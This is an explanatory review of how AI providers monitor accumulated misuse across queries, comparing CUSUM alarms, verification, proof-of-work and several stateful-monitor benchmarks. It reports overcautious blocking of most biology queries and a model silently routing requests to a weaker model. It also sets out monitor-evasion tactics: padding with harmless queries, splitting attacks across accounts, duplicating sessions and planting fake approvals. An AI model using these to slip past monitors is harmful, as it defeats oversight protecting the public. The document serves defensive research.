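Page judged such schemes by how many items an inspector examines, on average, before an alarm. For an ordinary user every alarm is false, so this number should be large. For a misuser it is the delay, so it should be small. The height of the alarm line affects the two very differently. In Wald's units, with the same rates of 1% and 5%, standard theory gives these figures:

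| Alarm line | Ordinary queries per false alarm | Queries before the monitor catches a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 22,000 | About 240 |
| 15 | At least 3.3 million | About 360 |
| 20 | At least 485 million | About 480 |

Each step up the table adds about 120 queries of delay and makes the guaranteed gap between false alarms about 150 times longer, so a provider could nearly eliminate false alarms caused by random noise by waiting a little longer. But the table assumes that honest users are all alike. A security tester whose queries the classifier marks 5% of the time would set off the alarm as quickly as a misuser, whatever the threshold.

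CUSUM also needs a lot of evidence. It can catch someone who makes hundreds of slightly suspicious requests, but the person who collects pieces A to E in five queries reaches a sum of only 0.15.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM within single conversations to detect attackers who gradually talk a model into giving a harmful answer. It sets κ to the average score of harmless conversations and adds a second, lower threshold. When the sum is between the two thresholds, the system simulates the next three turns with an attacker and with an honest user, and raises the alarm early if the two simulations differ enough. On average, it raised the alarm about one turn before the model would have complied.

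### Hiding misuse among ordinary queries

The subtraction that protects the researcher can also protect a misuser. Each ordinary query with a score of 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.01, which offsets part of the 0.6 the misuser adds each day. Sending 40 such queries a day delays the alarm from 17 days to 50, and sending 60 or more prevents it if the scores are steady. A program could send these queries automatically, and many misusers would send enough of them in their normal jobs.

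Real scores fluctuate, so a chance run of high ones would eventually trigger the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on how AI agents reuse remembered reasoning, reviews the statistical work on CUSUM with a badly chosen allowance. According to one earlier theorem, the average delay is infinite when the sum tends to drift down, though the paper points to a doubtful step in the proof. According to other work, the delay can exceed the average time to a false alarm, in which case the monitor would typically flag an honest user before the misuser.

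One remedy is to keep a separate sum for each hazardous subject, so questions about holiday plans don't offset questions about piece C. English hospitals already monitor deaths this way, with separate charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures, so good results in heart surgery can't hide bad results in treating infections. But every extra chart adds another chance of a false alarm, and a misuser can still lower the sum by asking harmless questions about the same subject.

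### Ten misusers among a million accounts

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to misusers. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 10 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

About one flag in 1,250 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about eight in a million. If the monitor checks every user afresh each month and its errors are independent from month to month, it will flag about 11% of honest users at least once in a year.

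An automatic ban on every flagged account would therefore remove 10,000 honest users to stop eight misusers. A banned misuser can often open another account, and an honest business may lose a tool it depends on. Some people might still accept the ban if one of the eight could otherwise cause a catastrophe. The errors would also be concentrated in particular groups. If 10,000 of the million accounts belong to professionals who work with the same hazardous material, a false-positive rate of 1% could mean that the monitor flags almost all of them and almost nobody else.

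Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million for the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the total is a poor guide to how many involved weapons or hacking. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The share of mistaken bans is probably between those two figures, because wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal but many of them won't bother.

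Staged review reduces the work people must do to find rare misuse. Suppose a slower, more expensive check examines the 10,008 flagged accounts and sends 90% of the misusers and 1% of the others to human reviewers. They then review about 107 accounts, seven of which belong to misusers. At 20 minutes each, that takes 36 hours instead of more than 3,300. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both read the same text in the same way. The second check also cannot catch the two misusers the first one missed.

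### How hospitals follow up an alarm

England's system for monitoring hospital deaths is a working example of staged review. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* explains that the alerts come from CUSUM charts, which compare actual deaths with the number expected for the same patients. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) traced what happened to 204 alerts sent between 2011 and 2013.

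Researchers at Imperial College first checked each alert and withheld some, such as those based on very few deaths. The hospital regulator then reviewed the rest and asked the hospital to investigate in 154 of the 204 cases. In 69% of these, the hospital found care it could improve, and in 25% it found failings that might have affected patients. In 13% it found no problem, or only an unusual mix of patients. Some of the other alerts were due solely to errors in the records.

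These results are encouraging, but the hospitals investigated themselves and were not compared with hospitals that had no alert. A careful reading of two dozen patients' notes might find something to improve at almost any hospital. The process was also slow: the median time from alarm to letter was 15 weeks, and investigations that reviewed patients' notes took a median of a year.

Hospitals with repeated alerts for the same condition reported problems with care less often than those with a single alert (52% compared with 75%). One possible reason is that an unusual but harmless feature of a hospital keeps triggering the same alert. A toxicologist's legitimate work could likewise trigger a misuse monitor every month, so an AI provider shouldn't assume that a fifth alarm is stronger evidence of misuse than the first.

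The hospital system can rely on its alerts more than an AI provider could. Its threshold allows each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. The system runs 122 charts for each of about 135 hospital groups, so at most about 16 of its roughly 90 alerts a year are false alarms. At the same 0.1% rate, a million AI accounts with ten misusers among them would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year.

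An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* recommends first checking whether the data are accurate. For an AI provider, that would mean checking whether several people share the account and whether the classifier misread the conversation.

### When the useful and dangerous levels are the same

Phenytoin has a narrow margin between its useful and toxic levels, but a doctor can aim for the middle of the useful range. With hazardous information, there may be no amount that is both useful and safe, because a toxicologist and an attacker may each need all five pieces to do their work.

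Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medical research that required handling dangerous material. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In computer security, Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and who authorised it. An exposure score doesn't include the person's identity or authorisation.

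A provider that can't separate the two groups can still choose which mistakes to make. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the company blocks although it knows they are probably harmless. When Fable 5 launched, the margin in biology was so wide that the safeguards blocked almost every biology query and sent it to a weaker model. An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Keeping a drug well below its toxic level does a patient little harm if a low dose works, whereas the margin for Fable 5 made the model unusable for professional biology research.

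Glukhov and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a safeguard limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, and an honest user wants to learn about some question of their own. The information that the user can expect to gain is at most

ε + what remains unknown about the user's question once the forbidden answer is known + movement towards permitted answers.

The last term measures how much the model's reply would raise an attacker's confidence in some harmless conclusion. If several forbidden questions are possible, the lowest of their limits applies.

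Suppose ε is 0.05 nats and the user's question has four equally likely answers, so there are 1.39 nats to learn. If the user's question is the same as the forbidden question, the middle term is zero. If we also leave out the last term, the user can learn at most 0.05 nats, under 4% of the total. If knowing the forbidden answer would settle only half of the user's question, the limit rises to 0.74 nats. The formula doesn't meaningfully restrict a gardener with an unrelated question, though a badly designed safeguard could still refuse to answer. The toxicologist loses information unless the safeguard can distinguish toxicologists from attackers and apply ε only to the attackers.

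### Refusals and what they reveal

Refusing the next answer is milder than a ban, because a user flagged by mistake loses one answer but keeps the account. But a refusal can itself reveal information, as Dwork warned about databases.

The problem arises in query auditing, in which a program refuses to give any answer that would expose an individual. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, warns that "Denials can reveal sensitive data!" Suppose the program has revealed that three people's salaries add up to 15, and someone now asks for the highest salary. If it is 7, the program can answer, because nobody can tell who earns what. If it is 5, all three must earn exactly 5, so the program refuses. But 5 is the only value it would refuse to give, so the refusal reveals all three salaries.

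The slides also describe a solution called simulatable auditing, in which the program decides whether to refuse using only the earlier questions and answers, never the true answer to the new question. The user could work out the same decision alone, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. In the salary example, the program would have to refuse every time because 5 is always possible, so people lose many answers that would have been safe. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) adds that automatic tools for checking every query are infeasible.

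An attacker with several accounts could reconstruct much of an AI provider's secret list of dangerous combinations by testing which ones lead to a refusal. The provider could hide which pieces matter by refusing every question on the subject, but this would block more honest users.

It could also hide the refusal by giving a worse answer without saying so. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 silently sent some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Researchers objected, and Anthropic agreed to make these safeguards visible. A hidden downgrade gives attackers less to learn from, but honest users may rely on a poor answer without knowing there is a decision to appeal. This harm is serious because only about one in 1,250 flags is correct.

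### Verified access for professionals

If the difference between research and misuse lies in who is asking, the provider can check who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers for security professionals:

| Tier | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
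| Red Team (authorised simulated attacks) | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized (tests of critical infrastructure) | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals may have to show government ID and take a live selfie. Red teams need further evidence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a violation. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data. The company has a similar programme for life scientists.

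OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, also checks government identification. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must now log in with a physical security key or return to ordinary access. The requirement makes sense because a verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one.

Verification would make the monitor's flags more informative. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 false flags come from professionals, all of whom verify their accounts. If the monitor stops flagging them for their normal work, about 2,000 false flags remain, and one flag in 250 is correct instead of one in 1,250. The gain is smaller if a misuser passes the checks, so the provider still has to watch verified accounts for work outside their stated purpose.

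The version of CUSUM in *Debate*, a method from hospital statistics, adjusts for each patient's risk. If *p* is the expected chance of death and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a death adds ln(2/(1 + *p*)) to the sum. The death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68, and the death of one with a 30% risk adds 0.43. A misuse monitor could similarly give an alarming question less weight when the user's verified job makes such a question likely.

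The checks exclude some honest people. An independent researcher can't enter the higher tiers, and a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration and at least two certified testers, among other evidence. Students and people in countries with poor official records may have even less evidence to offer. Others have good reason not to link a passport to their account.

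### Making each further answer cost more

A provider could also let everyone continue but require more computation from users as leakage accumulates. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested this against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. Before users can read an answer, their computers must find a piece of text that a standard scrambling calculation turns into a number starting with *k* zeros in binary. This takes 2*ᵏ* attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

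The difficulty depends on the user's history. The system uses a measure from differential privacy to estimate how much information each answer reveals, then adds up the estimates for each user. It compares this total with an ordinary user's expected total after the same number of queries. The required computing time grows exponentially with the difference. Like κ in CUSUM, this comparison protects people who send many ordinary queries.

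Dziedzic and colleagues tried the system on several sets of images. The results for a model that recognises handwritten digits were:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10,000 | 73.6 seconds | 83.9 seconds | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated images | 10,000 | 73.6 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 98.7% |
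| Attacker with images of digits | 8,000 | 58.9 seconds | 67.1 seconds | 99.5% |

The ordinary user waited 14% longer, while the attacker with unrelated images needed almost six hours instead of just over a minute. But the attacker with normal-looking images also waited only 14% longer and made the best copy. That attacker needs a supply of realistic images, which may be hard to get. Someone who splits a harmful project into everyday questions is much like the attacker with normal-looking images, because the questions already look ordinary.

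People could also avoid exponentially longer puzzles by using several accounts. Suppose the computing time doubles for every 100 units of excess leakage. A person with 1,000 units on one account faces puzzles 1,024 times as long, but with 100 units on each of ten accounts, the puzzles are only twice as long. For such cases, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle length separately for each query, which they leave to future work. That would remove the advantage of extra accounts, but it would also mean scoring each query on its own again, so five harmless-looking questions would each get a short puzzle.

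Laurie and Clayton (2004) objected to proposals to stop junk email by making senders' computers solve puzzles. Spammers can steal computing power from other people's insecure machines, and puzzles hard enough to stop them would also stop many legitimate senders. Puzzles would work even less well for protecting hazardous information. Copying a model takes thousands or millions of answers, so even a small puzzle before each one adds up to a lot of computation. But a person who needs only five answers could leave a computer running for six hours before each one and finish in little more than a day.

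## Tests of monitors that remember earlier queries

Several research groups have built stateful monitors, which keep information from earlier queries, and tested them against tasks split into harmless-looking parts. Some monitors reread the whole conversation, and others keep only the most suspicious queries. One records which pieces of a project each user has received, and two compare each request with other users' requests. Monitors with memory usually caught a larger share of the attacks, but nearly all the attacks were simulated. The tests also count false alarms in different units (per request, per conversation or per user), so their results can't be ranked.

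### Rereading the conversation

The simplest way to give a monitor memory is to show it everything the user has asked so far. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) tests this within single conversations. At each new request, a small language model checks whether that request and all the earlier ones add up to something harmful. The dataset contains 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. These split versions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The monitor defended successfully in 93% of cases, outperformed larger models while cutting costs by 90%, and held up when attackers mixed in random harmless tasks.

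The scoring may explain some of that. According to Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a monitor gets credit on these tasks for any flag at or before the step where the harm becomes possible, however early. They took the agent tasks from the same collection and measured when monitors raise their first flag. A flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. These are the results for one monitoring model, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

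| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |

(Each figure uses the threshold that favours it most, and timing was about 12 points worse on average when Pramod and colleagues fixed the threshold beforehand.)

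Reading the history raised monitors' recall considerably, but most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Early flags may be an advantage when monitoring accumulated exposure, because the aim is to intervene before the last piece appears. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that only one came before anything harmful had appeared.

Early suspicion also causes false alarms. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but had the agent refuse at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies, although the user had received nothing harmful.

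The benchmark also supports judging the model's actions rather than the user's requests. A second set of attacks hid the harmful instruction in an email or other material that the agent read. The monitor that judged requests scored 0.52 (0.5 is chance), and the one that judged actions scored 0.985. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

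### Keeping the most suspicious queries

A user's full history can be too long to reread at every request. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues first tried a rolling window of only the latest queries, up to about 100. It worked when half of the queries were harmful. But an attacker can push harmful queries out of the window by asking enough harmless ones.

Their alternative keeps up to 30 queries with the highest suspicion scores, regardless of when the user asked them. A language model reads these together and decides whether to block the user. The test used simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier queries. The harmless users also asked about hazardous biology, in questions derived from ones that leading models answer freely, so the monitor could not succeed by recognising the subject alone. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score for separating harmful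 from harmless rose from 0.71 when judging single queries to 0.86 when judging users. A smaller safety classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so memory seems to help more when the model reading it is better at connecting the queries.

Suppose 20 of a user's 400 queries belong to a harmful project. The latest 50 queries contain 2.5 of them on average. If a harmful query gets a higher suspicion score than a harmless one 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.76), and both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the 30 highest-scoring queries contain about six. That raises the harmful share from 5% to 20%, but the other 24 queries are harmless. Brown and colleagues found that mixing in harmless queries could still raise the false-positive rate significantly for every classifier they tried.

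A long enough context window doesn't solve this problem. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same histories in three forms: one session at a time, as a complete log, or as an excerpt of up to 50 messages. To make the excerpt, software measures how far each message is from typical acceptable requests for that agent's job, drops the ordinary ones, and weights the rest according to how unusual they are. If more than 50 remain, it merges similar messages and adds their weights. The weights never decay.

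The test had 26 attacks and 28 harmless histories, half of which were designed to look suspicious. In a second round, a stronger model reworded the sessions that had looked harmful on their own, trying up to six times to get each past the single-session monitor. It had to keep details such as file names and web addresses, which could connect the sessions.

| What the model reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms on suspicious-looking harmless histories (of 14) |
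|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Complete log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| Excerpt | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The complete log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so nothing was cut off. But with the complete log, the model missed six reworded attacks that it caught when it read one session at a time, probably because a few suspicious sessions looked like minor anomalies among many ordinary ones. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar finding that when AI agents spread sabotage over several code changes, showing monitors more history did not help, but tracking the build-up of suspicion did.

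Azarafrooz calls every number in the test directional because the samples are small. The test also favored the excerpt, because the rewording targeted only the single-session monitor and the model received different instructions for reading the excerpt. The attacks did not test the rule for adding weights, because the longest attack history had 40 messages, too few to fill the 50 places. The result is modest evidence for leaving out ordinary messages before a model looks for a pattern.

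### Recording what each user has obtained

Isak and Dressman built the detector Magnet in response to their experiments with split tasks. It discards the wording of the queries and records each distinct piece of a project that a user has obtained. A language model identifies these pieces from the assistant's outputs alone. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a set share of the pieces listed for any one project.

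Isak and Dressman compared it with two other detectors on 336 histories, using the same language model for all three. The harmless histories were real ChatGPT conversations and failed attempts at the attacks. The compressed-history detector selects the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and produces one overall verdict. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is low if either is low.

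| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95.5% | 84.0% |

These percentages match a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. If those were the counts, the single-session detector caught 75 attacks with three false alarms, the compressed history caught 121 with seven, and Magnet caught 126 with six. Remembering earlier sessions therefore helps a lot, but using a union instead of a compressed history adds only five caught attacks and removes one false alarm. Precision is high largely because half of the histories were attacks. Six false alarms in 168 harmless histories is a false-positive rate of 3.6%. In a real provider's traffic, where misuse is rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber correct flags.

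Two further tests examined whether an attacker could hide the evidence. When Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to dilute an attack, they reported in their results section that every detector's F1 score stayed about the same. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that such dilution makes the compressed-history detector less accurate. Dilution therefore can't be used as an argument against compression.

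It rests more on duplication. The team copied one session of an attack up to 25 times, so that the copies would crowd other evidence out of the 20 places. They measured recall from a baseline of 100 attacks:

| Copies of one session | Compressed history | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compressed history does much worse at 20 and 25 copies, as expected, but it is ahead at 15. Magnet's recall also fell from 73% to 62%, which should not happen, because copying a session can't remove a piece from a union. The language model probably marks the same material differently from one reading to the next. If that alone can move recall by around ten points, the three-point lead in the main test is weak evidence that the union is better.

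The test also suits Magnet's design because it counted people who tried an attack and failed as harmless, though a provider might want to know about them. The experiments covered only two kinds of project, and Magnet can detect a project only if someone has written a list for it.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

Magnet assumes that each attacker uses one account, but the online monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* does not. Brown and colleagues tested it on an attack in which a supervising model receives a hacking exercise, disguises its parts as ordinary engineering work and gives them to agents on separate accounts.

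An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Software then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and assigns the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from any account. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster. The software keeps each cluster's suspicious entries and removes duplicates. When the highest few scores in a cluster total more than a threshold, and enough entries are individually suspicious, a language model reads the entries together and decides whether to refuse the new request. A fairly high score on the new request can also trigger this review. Reviews are rare enough that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

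Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
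| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that works across accounts also caught attacks sooner. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 times as much harmless traffic, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The table can't show this directly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. But high recall did require a higher false-positive rate when there was more harmless traffic. With ten times as much harmless traffic, the monitor reached 87.2% recall with a false-positive rate of no more than 3.09%. With 100 times as much, reaching 85.0% recall required a rate of 4.30%.

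A likely explanation is that harmless requests fill the clusters. Suppose an attack leaves five requests in a cluster, each with a score of 0.4, and the alarm goes off when the top five scores add up to 2. If one in 200 harmless requests on the same subject also scores 0.4, then 1,000 harmless requests add an average of five such scores, enough to set off the alarm without any attack, while 100 add an average of only half of one. The provider could raise the threshold, but then the attack would no longer reach it. Real traffic may be far more lopsided than 100 to 1, so the advantage in practice could be smaller still.

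Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. Renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so the team made the monitor consult several related clusters. The attempts also revealed that ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. This is evidence for letting suspicion fade, though the team instead removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

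The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to, because attackers reused variants of the same trick under different accounts. It caught attackers in 528 of the 644 sessions where they planted fake approvals to fool the reviewing model. But people who attack the same exercises for two months leave many more traces than someone who needs five answers and gets each on the first try. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who disguises the parts well enough can still complete some of the work.

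### Blocking requests in anonymous traffic

Parts of a project can share a purpose but differ in subject, and an ordinary embedding will place them far apart. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an embedding on complete harmful requests and their parts, so that it would place each request and its parts near one another and away from harmless requests.

TwinGate works without any information about who sent a request. If a new request is nearly identical to an earlier one, it receives the same verdict. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks it if the trained embedding places it close enough to any one earlier request. Sun and colleagues assembled 3.62 million requests, including the parts of 8,681 harmful projects, and tested the system on projects it had not seen in training. They also tried requiring two or three earlier matches:

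| Earlier matches required | Harmful projects interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

The false-positive rate was below 0.2% throughout. Requiring more matches before blocking did not help here, because it let more answers through and many projects never produced enough matches. When the monitor required only one match, the attacker typically received one or two answers before the first block.

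An interrupted attacker can try again, so Sun and colleagues also ran live attacks. TwinGate reduced their success rate from about 99% to 9%. The rate rose to 16% when the attacker reworded every request, and to 18% when the attacker used a copy of the trained model to optimise the text against it.

The low false-positive rate is per request. At 0.2%, someone who sends 1,000 requests has an 86% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. The harmless requests came from general collections of chatbot instructions, so the rate for a toxicologist is probably higher. TwinGate also treats all users' requests as doses to one body, so it can block a student who asks about B because a stranger asked about A.

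One TwinGate processor can hold about 6 million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. Sun and colleagues therefore tested how accurate the system is once its memory is full. They spaced the parts of each attack as far apart as possible. When the memory was full, the system merged similar old requests and kept those that new requests had matched recently. Accuracy held up well when the memory had room for 25% of the traffic, fell noticeably at 15% and dropped sharply at 10%.

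This is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring the effect of forgetting, and the result is fairly encouraging. But the memory limit is set as a share of the traffic, so the memory must grow with the period it covers. To catch someone who waits a month between questions, a service with 1,000 requests a second would need room for about 650 million requests. Storing them would take over 100 such processors for each of TwinGate's two databases, unless the service used another kind of storage.

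Sun and colleagues also tested a monitor modelled on the sequential one, which reads a fixed window of recent requests. Its false-positive rate was above 10%, nearly 100 times TwinGate's at the same recall. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the original was designed for one person's conversation, while the version tested here read a mixture of strangers' requests. Still, it shows that 93% success within a conversation is weak evidence of success on traffic from many people.

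### When length gives the answer away

A monitor can also do well in a test for the wrong reason. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, an older dataset of 1,800 conversations. Every harmful conversation in it has three user messages, and every harmless one has a single message. A program could separate them perfectly just by counting messages.

This flaw particularly favours monitors that accumulate scores. If every message adds even a small positive score, three messages will usually total more than one message, so a monitor that simply adds up scores could do very well on CoSafe but flag every heavy user in practice. Mishra and colleagues responded by writing 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each, pairing harmful conversations with harmless ones on the same topic.

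Making conversations equal in length does not make a dataset realistic. On a reworded version of these conversations, three existing language-model judges scored almost 1.0. Mishra and colleagues then ran the test on harmful conversations written by people, again with equal lengths. One judge, Llama Guard 3, fell to 0.695, while another stayed at 0.997. The researchers' own model, trained only on the artificial conversations, scored 0.919.

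The same question applies to the other tests. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues drew the number of queries from the same range for harmful and harmless users, which is a good safeguard. Isak and Dressman do not report matching their harmless histories to the attacks in length or topic. A union is less sensitive than a sum to the history's length, but false entries still become more likely as it grows.

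### Sum, decay and union on the same traffic

The monitors differ in whose queries they combine, how they combine them and what they forget:

| Monitor | Whose queries it combines | Accumulation rule | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor | One conversation | Rereads all the requests together | Everything, when the conversation ends |
| Brown and colleagues (2025) | One user | Reads the 30 highest-scoring queries together | Lower-scoring queries |
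| Azarafrooz | One history across sessions | Keeps unusual messages and adds weights when it merges them | Ordinary messages |
| Magnet | One user | Union of the pieces obtained | No piece it has recorded |
| Brown and colleagues (2026) | Similar requests from all accounts | Sum of the highest few scores, then a review | Duplicates and low-scoring entries |
| TwinGate | All traffic | One similar earlier request is enough | Old requests, when memory is full |

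None of these papers compares a sum, a decaying sum and a union on the same traffic. Isak and Dressman come closest, but they tested the union against a compressed history and did not test a sum or decay. Corll's peak-plus-accumulation score improves on an average within one conversation, but Corll did not compare the three methods either.

The existing results can't be combined to fill this gap because the systems differ in several ways at once. Magnet reads outputs, while the compressed-history detector selects suspicious messages, so a difference in their results could come from what they read as much as from how they add it up. A fair comparison would use one classifier to score every answer and mark its pieces, apply the three rules to those same records, and set each rule's threshold to give the same false-positive rate.

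The test would also need dated queries. A decaying sum differs from a plain one only if time passes, and none of these tests describes attackers who wait weeks or months between queries. TwinGate's test of limited memory measures waiting by the number of other requests that arrive between an attacker's queries. The harmless users should include professionals who collect all five pieces for their work. A union would flag them all, so leaving them out would make the union look more accurate than it is.
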